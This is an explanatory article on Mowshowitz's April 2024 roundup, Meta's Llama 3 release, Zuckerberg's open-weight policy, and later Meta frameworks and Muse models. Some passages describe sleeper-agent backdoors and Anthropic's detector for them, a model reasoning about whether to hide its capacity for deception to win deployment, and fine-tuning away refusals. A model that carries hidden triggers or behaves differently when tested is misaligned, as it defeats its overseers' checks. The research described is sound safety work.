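# "AI #61: Meta Trouble": Llama 3 and the open-weight debate of April 2024

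## What did the roundup of 25 April 2024 report?

"AI #61: Meta Trouble" is an issue of a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It came out on 25 April 2024, a week after Meta released the first two of its Llama 3 language models and a day after the company reported its first-quarter earnings. The title refers to the fall in Meta's share price after the earnings report. Most of Mowshowitz's assessment of the models is in a longer companion post, "On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg", which he published on 22 April.

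Mowshowitz writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In the 2026 episode *Pick Your Poison*, the podcast The Cognitive Revolution said he writes more than five long posts a week and introduced him as the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicle. His numbered roundups collect a week of product news, research and online argument, with his own comments, under headings that mostly recur. The series is still going. *LessWrong posts by Zvi*, a podcast feed of narrated versions, lists number 189 under 8 October 2026, 128 weeks and 128 issues after number 61.

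The issue came out on 25 April 2024, but the copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum, is dated 5 May because the forum's usual automatic import of Mowshowitz's posts failed. A reader commenting on the next issue, *AI #62*, had noticed that this one was missing and posted a link to the original, whose address contains the earlier date. When Mowshowitz writes of earnings "yesterday", he therefore means 24 April.

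### Llama 3 at its release

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their leading models closed, meaning that they kept the weights to themselves and let others use the models only through a product or paid access. Meta released Llama 3 with open weights, which anyone could download. Meta calls this "open source", although its licence has restrictions. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to change how a finished model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical questions, and someone else might fine-tune it to remove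 its refusals.

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The same day, its chatbot, Meta AI, began to reach users of Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, running on Llama 3, as Platformer reported in *How Meta is paving the way for synthetic social networks*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the strategy in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview timed to coincide with the release. The Letter Two (2024), a technology newsletter, reported on 24 April that Meta was still training a third model with 400 billion parameters. The final version had 405 billion.

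Llama 3 differed from Llama 2 mainly in the amount of training text, which was about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Only a little over 5% of it was in languages other than English. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Mowshowitz called that small in the companion post.

Meta's own figures put both models at the top of their size class, and its preview of the unfinished model showed scores close to those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best. In the companion post, Mowshowitz wrote that he looks at benchmarks for context but never trusts them, because developers can game them, on purpose or by accident. He worried in particular that Llama 3's huge training set might have included some of the test questions, since a model that has memorised the answers scores higher than its ability warrants.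 By the following week, researchers had rebuilt GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, with new questions, and the results suggested that test questions had got into several developers' training data. In *AI #62* Mowshowitz wrote that, if anything, the results made him think Meta more scrupulous than he had expected.

He put more weight on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Within days of its release, the 70-billion-parameter model ranked ahead of every other open model there and among the leading closed ones, though the strongest versions of GPT-4 and Claude stayed above it overall. These votes measure what people like in a short exchange, which is not quite the same as ability. Still, the result was notable for a model that anyone could download, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in *AI #61* that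 everyone was impressed and that these were "definitely strong models". They were strong by the standard of April 2024, but Llama 3 is no longer a sensible choice for demanding work, and Meta has since moved to a line of models named Muse, whose smallest member the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described on his weblog.

### Training compute, and why the small models saw so much text

A simple rule gives a fair estimate of the computing that went into each model:

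training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The first pass through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. A second pass, backwards through the model to work out how each weight should change, takes about four more. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the total is about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Running a finished model needs only the first pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

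| Model | Training operations | Training tokens per parameter | Operations per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1,875 | 16 billion |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 214 | 140 billion |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 37 | 810 billion |

The estimate for the largest model can be checked against its training time, which Willison gives as 30.84 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips used for training). Dividing the estimated operations by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip. This is around a third of the peak speed of the Nvidia chips Meta used, a believable rate for a training run of this size.

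The third column is unusual. A common rule of thumb at the time was to use about 20 tokens per parameter to get the strongest model from a fixed amount of computation. Meta used more than ninety times that for its smallest model. By the same rule, using those 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens would probably have produced a stronger model.

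But the 77-billion-parameter model would also have needed nearly ten times as much computation to run. Developers train a model once but run it every time somebody asks a question. On these figures, the 8-billion model uses about 139 billion fewer operations per token than the larger one, so after about 5 trillion tokens it has saved as much computation as its training took. If a hundred million people each exchanged 1,000 tokens a day with it, that would take less than two months. Overtraining a small model therefore makes sense for a company planning to offer an assistant to users of Facebook and WhatsApp. It also suits outsiders, since a small model fits on cheaper hardware.

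Mowshowitz wrote in the companion post that he regards compute as potential strength, which a developer still needs skill to turn into a useful model. He added that plenty of companies had spent heavily on computing without getting their money's worth. Investors were about to raise similar doubts about Meta.

### The fall in Meta's shares

Meta announced its results after the stock market closed on Wednesday 24 April. It earned $4.71 a share, above the roughly $4.30 analysts had expected, and revenue was in line with expectations, according to *Meta, post-Q1 2024* (2024), a post on a personal blog. Meta forecast revenue of $36.5 billion to $39 billion for the following quarter. The midpoint, $37.75 billion, was below the $38.5 billion analysts had expected. Wagner (2024) reported in *Meta's stock sags under the weight of aggressive AI spending* that the company also planned to spend billions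 of dollars more than expected that year because of AI.

Mowshowitz reported in the roundup that Meta's revenues were strong, that it was investing heavily in AI, and that investors "took Meta stock down 15%". That figure was right early on 25 April but too high for the full day. The shares were down 15% before the market opened, according to *Meta, post-Q1 2024*. A Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Meta and Reasonable Doubt* said they fell by as much as 16% on Thursday morning, the biggest drop since October 2022. They then recovered somewhat and closed about 10.6% below Wednesday's close. Axios, in *Mark Zuckerberg defends Facebook's AI strategy as stock plunges* (2024), put the fall at more than 10%. Mowshowitz was writing that day and most likely used the latest figure available.

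Zuckerberg had expected the reaction and asked investors for patience on the earnings call. Fortune's *You can't blame investors for being skeptical of Meta's enormous AI outlay* (2024) reported his reminder that Meta had "historically seen a lot of volatility in our stock" while it was building up a new product that did not yet earn money. He added that such investments had paid off in the past for "investors who have stuck with us" (Tech Brew, 2024). He also said that AI might make money through smart glasses and through features that draw more people to Meta's apps and so bring in advertising.

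AI spending alone may not explain the fall. Jack Ablin, an investment officer whom Fortune quoted, thought that disappointment over revenue was "overshadowing any optimism about AI", and Axios also pointed to the forecast of slower growth. The two concerns are hard to separate, because a company whose sales are growing fast can spend heavily without alarming investors. Mowshowitz's summary omits the forecast, which makes the fall look more like investors' judgment of AI than it was.

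Mowshowitz had already decided that the market was getting AI wrong. The companion post, written before Meta's earnings, has a section headed "The Efficient Market Hypothesis is False", a reference to the theory that share prices already reflect all public information. Meta's shares had done about 3% worse than the falling Nasdaq index in the days around the Llama 3 release, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies buy, had lost 10% on no direct news. Mowshowitz considered the proposed explanations, including Apple's removal of WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store, but found them too small to account for the falls. He concluded that the market was "asleep at the wheel", though he allowed that any single company might still be overvalued.

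The argument depends on Llama 3 having been good for Meta's profits, but giving away a strong model does not obviously raise them. An investor could have believed Mowshowitz's forecast for AI and still doubted that Meta would profit from it. In the argument's favor, Meta's investors had panicked before. Stratechery recalled arguing eighteen months earlier, after the previous crash, that the company was in much better shape than investors thought.

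### The rest of the issue

The roundup's contents list has 21 entries, most with a one-line joke or summary. The first news section covers useful things people were doing with language models. In it, Mowshowitz passes on a tip for writing instructions to Claude, Anthropic's model, with XML tags (labels that mark where each part of a text begins and ends). He also disputes a claim by the head of the AI company Imbue that agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, only empower people who can code their own. He replies that almost nobody wants to do any setup work. Mowshowitz originally wrote in this section that Claude had hypnotised a willing user, but later added a correction saying that he had misread the example, though he still believed Claude could do it. Later entries cover image generation, deepfakes, jobs and a robot dog with a flamethrower.

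Two entries concern safety research. Mowshowitz remarks in his introduction that while Meta was shipping models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shipped papers. The line for Anthropic is "Sleeper agents, detected and undetected". A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a particular cue appears and then does something harmful. Anthropic had deliberately built such models and found in January 2024 that ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that a deceptive model may behave well for bad reasons. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz described a model that was offered deployment if it said the Moon landing was fake. It reasoned that lying would reveal its capacity for deception, so it told the truth.

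On 23 April Anthropic published a simple method for detecting its own sleeper agents, models it had trained to behave badly when given certain prompts. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a detector. The detector scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well it separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones, where guessing scores 50%. Anthropic cautioned that its researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, which may have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive during normal training might look different inside.

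The roundup's line on Google DeepMind is "Problems with agents, problems with manipulation". Two of the laboratory's publications from that April fit the description. One is a book-length study of the ethics of advanced AI assistants, which plan and act on a user's behalf. It covers questions such as whose interests an assistant should serve when its user's wishes conflict with other people's. The other is about persuasion by AI and distinguishes giving people reasons from exploiting their weaknesses. Both are works of analysis, without an experimental result comparable to Anthropic's.

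People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are often told that they really want to halt the technology by force. Mowshowitz announces with some amusement that someone finally does want this, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He is almost certainly referring to Carlson's conversation that month with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which Mind Matters covered in *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI* (2024). Rogan suggested that AI might become a kind of god. Carlson rejected the idea because people had made AI, but he expected it to escape human control. "If it's bad for people, we should strangle it in its crib," he said, according to All Israel News, and he asked why nobody should "just blow up the data centers". Both remarks were conditional on AI being the threat that Rogan had described.

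The contents list has no section on regulation, a regular subject of the series. The subject returned a week later in *AI #62*, where Mowshowitz wrote a few paragraphs on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and left the detailed analysis to a separate post.

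## What did Zuckerberg commit to, and what has Meta done since?

When Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models, it was still training the largest, and Zuckerberg had not firmly promised to release its weights. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised the question several times in their interview of 18 April 2024. Zuckerberg wanted to keep releasing models but allowed for two exceptions. Meta would hold back a model it thought irresponsible to release, and it might hold one back if the model itself became Meta's product.

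### The safety exception

In the transcript in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg called Meta "very pro open source" but added, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He was inclined to think that releasing models helped both other developers and Meta, which could use their improvements. Meta would withhold a model's weights if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and it felt that releasing them would be irresponsible. He wanted to decide model by model because he thought nobody could predict how the technology would develop.

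Patel asked Zuckerberg what change would make him hesitate over Llama 4 or Llama 5, and Zuckerberg did not name one. He said any product can behave badly, which is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate the behaviour, so he cared about which harms Meta would be unable to mitigate. He thought there were too many possible harms to list in advance, but he expected a classification to emerge over time, as it had on Meta's social networks, where the company looks for 18 or 19 categories of harmful behaviour.

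Patel objected that Meta can add a filter or ban a user on Facebook at any time, but once it has released a model, it depends largely on the fine-tuning that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train that away. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied. He thought most people would use the model as it came, though some would try to remove the safeguards, and he then turned to the danger of one institution having far stronger AI than everyone else. That danger may be a good reason to accept some risk, but it leaves unclear what his test means by mitigation. Almost any model passes if Meta only has to mitigate harm within its own apps, but the refusals built into Llama 3 hardly count if the protection must still work on a stranger's computer.

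Zuckerberg was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing models "for the foreseeable future", partly because outsiders would study each model and Meta could weigh their findings along with its own before deciding on the next. This approach is sensible if models become dangerous gradually. It helps less if a model is suddenly much more dangerous than the one before, because outsiders would be examining weights that Meta could no longer recall.

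### How giving a model away could pay

Patel then asked whether Meta would still give away a future model that cost $10 billion and passed every safety test. Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

Zuckerberg began his explanation by saying that Meta already publishes much of the infrastructure underneath its products, though not the code for Instagram. His main example was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta released the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers organised their production around them, and prices fell as volumes rose. He said this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

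Zuckerberg hoped for something similar with language models. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, and possibly more than $100 billion. If outside developers found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply, Meta could adopt their method. On $100 billion of spending, that would save $10 billion, the full cost of the model in Patel's example.

The saving does not need to be that large to justify releasing the weights. Meta pays to train the model either way, so the gain from release only has to exceed what Meta loses by letting competitors use the model. Zuckerberg thought this loss would be small while other companies had models of similar quality. But some of the savings would have come anyway, from Meta's own engineers or from work on other open models, and competitors could use the same methods. Zuckerberg gave the 10% figure as an illustration and did not estimate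 how much outsiders would contribute.

He also resented Apple and Google for controlling what software people can install on their phones. They take a share of other companies' revenue, but he said it bothered him more that Apple had several times stopped Meta from launching a feature. He feared that a few companies with closed models would gain the same power over anyone building on AI. This is a good argument for Meta to train its own model. Giving the model away needs a further argument, and Zuckerberg's was that other developers do not want gatekeepers either. If they built on Llama, Meta could use their tools and improvements, and its apps would still be different enough that sharing the model would not hurt the company.

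Llama's licence required the largest companies to negotiate with Meta before using the model, mainly so that cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon would share with Meta what they earned by reselling it. Zuckerberg did not know whether this income would be significant.

All of this assumes that the model is infrastructure. Zuckerberg acknowledged that it might become "more of the product itself", which would make releasing it a harder decision because Meta would be commoditizing its own product. He did not think that had happened yet. Earlier in the interview, he had compared his investors to Romans before the emperor Augustus, who supposedly understood peace only as the interval before the next attack. He said investors could likewise understand open source only as a stage before a company makes its technology proprietary, and he thought they were wrong.

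### Patel's request for a written limit

Near the end Patel said he wished Meta had a framework stating in advance which concrete findings would rule out releasing a model, or even using it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the Preparedness Framework that December. "That's a fair point on the existential risk side," Zuckerberg answered, but he did not agree to write a framework for Meta. He said Meta concentrated on harms it could already see, such as models helping people commit fraud or violence, and he expected these to remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Patel replied that a company of Meta's size could handle both.

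In the companion post, Mowshowitz judged that Zuckerberg was committed to open source "a lot but not without limit" and would deal with the limit when he reached it. He praised the interview but thought Zuckerberg "kept dodging" the question of a risk policy, presumably because Zuckerberg did not believe the dangerous capabilities would ever exist. The transcript mostly supports this. Zuckerberg thought shortages of energy and computing hardware made a sudden leap in intelligence unlikely, and he expected people to have time to adjust. But he conceded that bioweapons were a reasonable thing to worry about.

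Mowshowitz also suspected he and Zuckerberg might not disagree much about which capabilities would make release unwise. He saw this as another reason for Meta to write the threshold down. A written limit has little downside for a company that never expects to reach it, and it would have let outsiders check whether Meta kept its word.

### The letter of July 2024

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter model on 23 July 2024 as part of Llama 3.1, again with open weights. The same day, Zuckerberg published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which was much less guarded than the interview. "I believe that open-source is necessary for a positive AI future," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He predicted that AI would develop as operating systems had, with an open system like Linux becoming the standard. He also said more plainly than in April that Meta did not make its money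 by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost a closed developer.

Mowshowitz responded in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that Zuckerberg was "pledging fully to plow ahead unless prevented, no matter the situation". He wrote that Zuckerberg had sounded relatively reasonable in April, when he was willing to open some models and perhaps not others, but now treated openness as the answer to everything and did not mention catastrophic risk even to deny it. Mowshowitz thought the new model itself was almost certainly safe enough, based on experience with other models of similar ability. He did not think Meta's tests would have caught a serious danger, so he doubted that evidence of safety had much influenced the decision to release the model.

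"Pledging" is too strong, because Zuckerberg argued for open models in general and did not promise to release any particular future model. He did not withdraw what he had said in April, and the letter describes testing models for serious harm before release. Mowshowitz also offered a more cautious explanation, that this might be "Cheap Talk". Once Zuckerberg had decided to release the 405-billion-parameter model, he had every reason to sound fully committed to open models until he wanted to withhold one.

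Mowshowitz also thought the commercial argument contradicted itself. Zuckerberg said that Meta would lose little by giving Llama away because others had models as strong, but also that Meta had to build Llama at great expense to avoid depending on others. Both claims can be true if the other strong models are closed, because Meta would still need a model that no competitor could withdraw or restrict. But the argument for building Llama gets weaker as other companies release good open models, since Meta could build on those.

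### Meta writes its thresholds down

Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, ten months after Patel asked for one. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called it a refreshing concession from a company that had campaigned so hard for open models. It also pointed out that Meta had not acted entirely by choice. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a month after the interview, Meta and other developers had promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable.

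The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. Meta's staff describe how an attacker might bring one about, work out which abilities the attacker would need from an AI model, and test for those abilities. The outcomes include the spread of biological weapons capable of mass harm, and a fully automated break-in at a large company whose computers are well defended. Meta then assigns the model a level of risk:

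| Risk level | What the model would do for an attacker | What Meta says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards a catastrophe | May release it |
| High | Give significant help, without making the catastrophe possible | Limit access and hold back release until the risk is moderate |
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" the attack | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |

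Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reported that at the critical level only a small number of experts would keep access, under security meant to prevent theft. This is far more specific than anything Zuckerberg said in April 2024. It is also stricter in one respect, because the framework provides for abandoning a model, whereas he had spoken of withholding its weights.

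Meta's own staff still judge what counts as significant help. The threshold also covers only what a model "uniquely" enables, meaning what an attacker could not otherwise do, so Meta's model would no longer be unique if another developer had already released an equally dangerous one.

The Center for AI Policy's main complaint was that the framework covered only deliberate misuse by people. Patel had also asked about a model that deceived its own developers during training, and in 2025 Meta still had no threshold for that. In 2026 Meta replaced the framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added a third area, loss of control, to cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

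### Llama 4 and the change of tone in 2025

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights. It also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which had about two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta had planned to release Behemoth that spring but postponed it to the summer, and then to the autumn or later, as its engineers struggled to improve it enough. It had not released the model by the end of the year. The delay seems to have had more to do with disappointing results than with either of Zuckerberg's exceptions, danger and commercial value.

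Zuckerberg then reorganised Meta's AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 July 2025 he published a short letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning a highly capable assistant for each person. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter* summarised this as a promise to be thoughtful. Fortune recalled that he had left himself "some wiggle room" on the podcast a year earlier.

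Zuckerberg gave investors a fuller account on that day's earnings call. He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and he expected it to keep producing leading open models. But some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether releasing those would mainly help competitors. He also raised safety as a separate concern. So by mid-2025 Meta had given both commercial and safety reasons for holding models back, and Zuckerberg did not say which mattered more.

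### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, which had been getting a middling reception. Meta offered a private preview to selected partners, but other outside developers could not buy access. Fortune (2026) observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than competitors' paid models.

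Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gives no reason for withholding the weights, but it describes the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and says "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". On 9 July, Meta announced an improved version in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and it also came without open weights.

Meta resumed open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported. Meta also promised to open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That version came out a little over nine weeks later. By then Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported on 2 September that the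 company would not say whether it would open that model.

Meta released the larger model's weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta advertised that it would run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is just enough memory if each parameter takes up one byte. A year earlier Zuckerberg had worried that the largest models were impractical for outsiders, and this one is twice the size of the largest Llama 3 model.

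| Model | Announced | Weights as of mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters | July 2024 | Open |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Open |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, as a preview | Not released |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August 2026 | Open, as Muse Spark Open |
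| Muse Spark 1.3 | By early September 2026 | Closed |

Muse Spark Open is a little more restricted than "open" suggests. Its licence's commercial terms let "many developers", though not all, use the model free of charge. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated the release as a qualified change of direction, which seems right, since Meta released a strong model but kept a newer one to itself.

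### Safety or business?

Meta has not publicly said that it kept any Muse model closed because of a dangerous capability. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg gave an organisational reason for the pause in open releases. He wrote that with Meta Superintelligence Labs now "up and running", the company would soon go back to opening some of its models. That may be part of the reason, since a new group has plenty to do besides preparing weights for release. But it does not explain why a group able to put Muse Spark into Meta's apps for billions of users could not also publish the weights.

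The product exception from April 2024 fits the facts better. Meta built Muse Spark for its own apps, later offered developers the kind of paid access that closed companies sell, and plans to charge people who want more computing power than the free versions provide. When Zuckerberg explained why Meta could afford to give its models away, he had said that it did not sell access to them. This explanation is an inference from Meta's conduct, however, and the release of Muse Spark Open counts against a strong form of it. Meta evidently still sees some advantage in sharing a model closely related to the ones in its products, at least once it has a better one.

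Zuckerberg gave partly political reasons for returning to open models. He wrote that wide access would keep power from concentrating in a few institutions, and that American open models should be the best in the world. Fortune (2026) reported the August release as part of a publicity campaign about competition with Chinese developers. Meta had little extra incentive under European law, which exempts open models from some obligations. Constantin noted that the exemption does not cover the most capable models, so opening Muse Spark 1.3 would not have spared Meta the strictest rules.

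Safety was a condition of the October release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and said that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, so outsiders could download the model before they could read the complete case for its safety.

Zuckerberg has also given up some discretion, at least on paper. In the August essay he announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. In April 2024 he had spoken as though management alone would decide. The change is real but limited, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect those directors, and he acknowledges in the essay that Meta is "a founder-controlled company". The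 board's new power also extends only to stopping unsafe releases, so Meta is not obliged to open the weights of a model that passes.

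## How dangerous is it to release a model's weights?

Mowshowitz did not think the two Llama 3 models of April 2024 were dangerous. In the companion post he called their release "a normal business decision" and wrote that he cared about it only for what it implied about later releases. He disagreed with Meta about how a developer should judge whether a model is safe, and about where Meta's approach would lead once its models were much stronger.

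### Three groups of users

In its documentation for Llama 3, Meta left much of the safety work to developers who build products on the model. It offered filters that check what users type and what the model answers, and each developer could decide whether to use them. In the companion post, Mowshowitz summarized Meta's philosophy as treating safety as a property of a particular deployment, given the deployer's intentions, and not of the model itself.

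Mowshowitz sorted users into three groups. The first uses Llama 3 in good faith, and includes Meta when it puts the model into its own apps. Meta had to make sure the model behaved well for these users, and he assumed it probably had. The second wants something harmful from a copy that someone else runs, such as the chatbot on Meta's website, and has to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards. Somebody had already done this, but Mowshowitz did not blame Meta, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not prevent it either. The third fine-tunes the model, or downloads a version that someone else has fine-tuned, and ignores the filters. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training. Mowshowitz assumed that Meta had no plan for this group. "The hope is purely that the full power is not that dangerous," he wrote, and he allowed that it might not be.

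The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defended a view close to Meta's in *AI safety is not a model property*. A persuasive email to a bank's customers can be advertising or fraud, for example, and a model asked to write one usually cannot distinguish the two. They accepted some exceptions, such as content that is harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some precautions work best in the model and others in the product around it, so developers should not rule out either. A developer that releases open weights has less choice, because it controls very little after release. Against Mowshowitz's last group, the only protection Meta can offer is a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

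### Mowshowitz's estimates

In the companion post, Mowshowitz called the existential risk from the 8-billion and 70-billion models "essentially epsilon", meaning negligible. He thought releasing a GPT-4-class model, such as the largest Llama 3, was more than 99% but less than 99.9% likely to be directly safe, compared with a world in which nobody ever released such a model's weights. Compared with a world in which other developers release similar models anyway, he put the figure above 99.9%.

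These are judgments, and he did not define what would count as unsafe. He expected "some nastiness on the edges" in any case, so he evidently meant something worse than more spam and fraud.

The two estimates are consistent only if other releases are very likely. If *p* is the risk compared with no release, and *q* is the chance that someone else would soon release an equally capable model, one developer's release adds roughly *p* × (1 − *q*). A risk of 0.5% drops below 0.1% only if *q* is above 80%, and a risk of 1% requires *q* to be above 90%. A *q* that high was a reasonable forecast in 2024. The day after Meta released its 405-billion-parameter model, the French company Mistral released the weights of a strong model for research use, as Mowshowitz noted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*. But every developer can make the same calculation. If five companies each expect the others to release, each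 can treat the risk it adds as close to zero, even though together they expose the world to all of *p*.

Mowshowitz limited his estimates to direct safety because he thought the main dangers were indirect. Competitors might rush their safety checks to stay ahead of Meta, and others could use the model to help train stronger ones. He also worried about the precedent. When Llama 2 came out, he had said that Llama 4 was the model that concerned him, and he repeated this in the companion post. He thought releasing Llama 4 would probably be fine, but added, "I notice my lack of confidence." After Meta released the 405-billion-parameter model, he again put the chance that it was safe enough at above 99%, but he expected that if Meta kept releasing the weights of stronger models, one would eventually be catastrophically unsafe.

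He also saw an advantage in releasing models early. If open models were going to expose weaknesses in email, social media or computer security, he wanted people to find out while the models were still limited and there was time to change course.

### Marginal risk

Mowshowitz's second estimate is of marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which came out two months before Llama 3, proposed a procedure for assessing it. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how large the risk is and what defences exist without open models. The analyst then asks how much risk open models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

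The group applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from fraudulent emails to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete did not make them wrong. The group then worked through two cases itself and got very different results.

| | Finding software flaws to attack | Faking sexual images of real people |
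|---|---|---|
| Before open models | Attackers already had automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping software already produced such images |
| What open models had added by February 2024 | No known case of successful malicious use | Far easier to fake images of a chosen person, with several real incidents |
| Defence | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first | Websites can take images down, but nobody can withdraw the models |
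| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The second case shows that open-weight models had already caused serious harm by early 2024, though these were image generators, not language models. Some could run on a phone, so it was too late to stop people from getting them.

Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumptions behind the low rating in the first case: defenders keep better access than attackers to the best tools and use them, and stronger models do not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The rating therefore applies to the models of early 2024 and may not hold for later ones. The group also thought it unclear how much keeping a model closed would help, because defenders routinely search for flaws too, and a developer monitoring its users could not easily tell which of them were attackers.

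On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for an attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. This supports Mowshowitz's low estimates for the models of that year. His worry about later models mostly falls outside the framework, which leaves aside dangers nobody has thought of and scenarios in which AI escapes human control. The framework also does not settle who has the burden of proof. Incomplete evidence of danger is a fair reason to keep selling a product that the maker can recall, but a weaker reason to release weights, because a developer who turns out to be wrong cannot take them back.

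### The smallpox question

In their April 2024 interview, Patel asked Zuckerberg about a case in which the marginal risk would be large. He imagined showing a future model his Petri dish and having it explain why his smallpox sample had not grown and what to change. Patel said models were then nowhere near this good and were more like Google search, but he asked how Meta would mitigate the risk if anyone could fine-tune such a model. Zuckerberg conceded the problem and, when Patel returned to it, offered two answers. A developer could try not to train certain knowledge into the model, and other AI could help people understand the threat and balance the bad actor. Zuckerberg accepted that without such a balance "that could be a risk".

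A year later, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving knowledge out works. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless. This filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

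The researchers tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer.

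The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of this (each step is one small adjustment of the weights), but the filtered models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best of the older safeguards, but it did not restore the missing biology to the filtered models.

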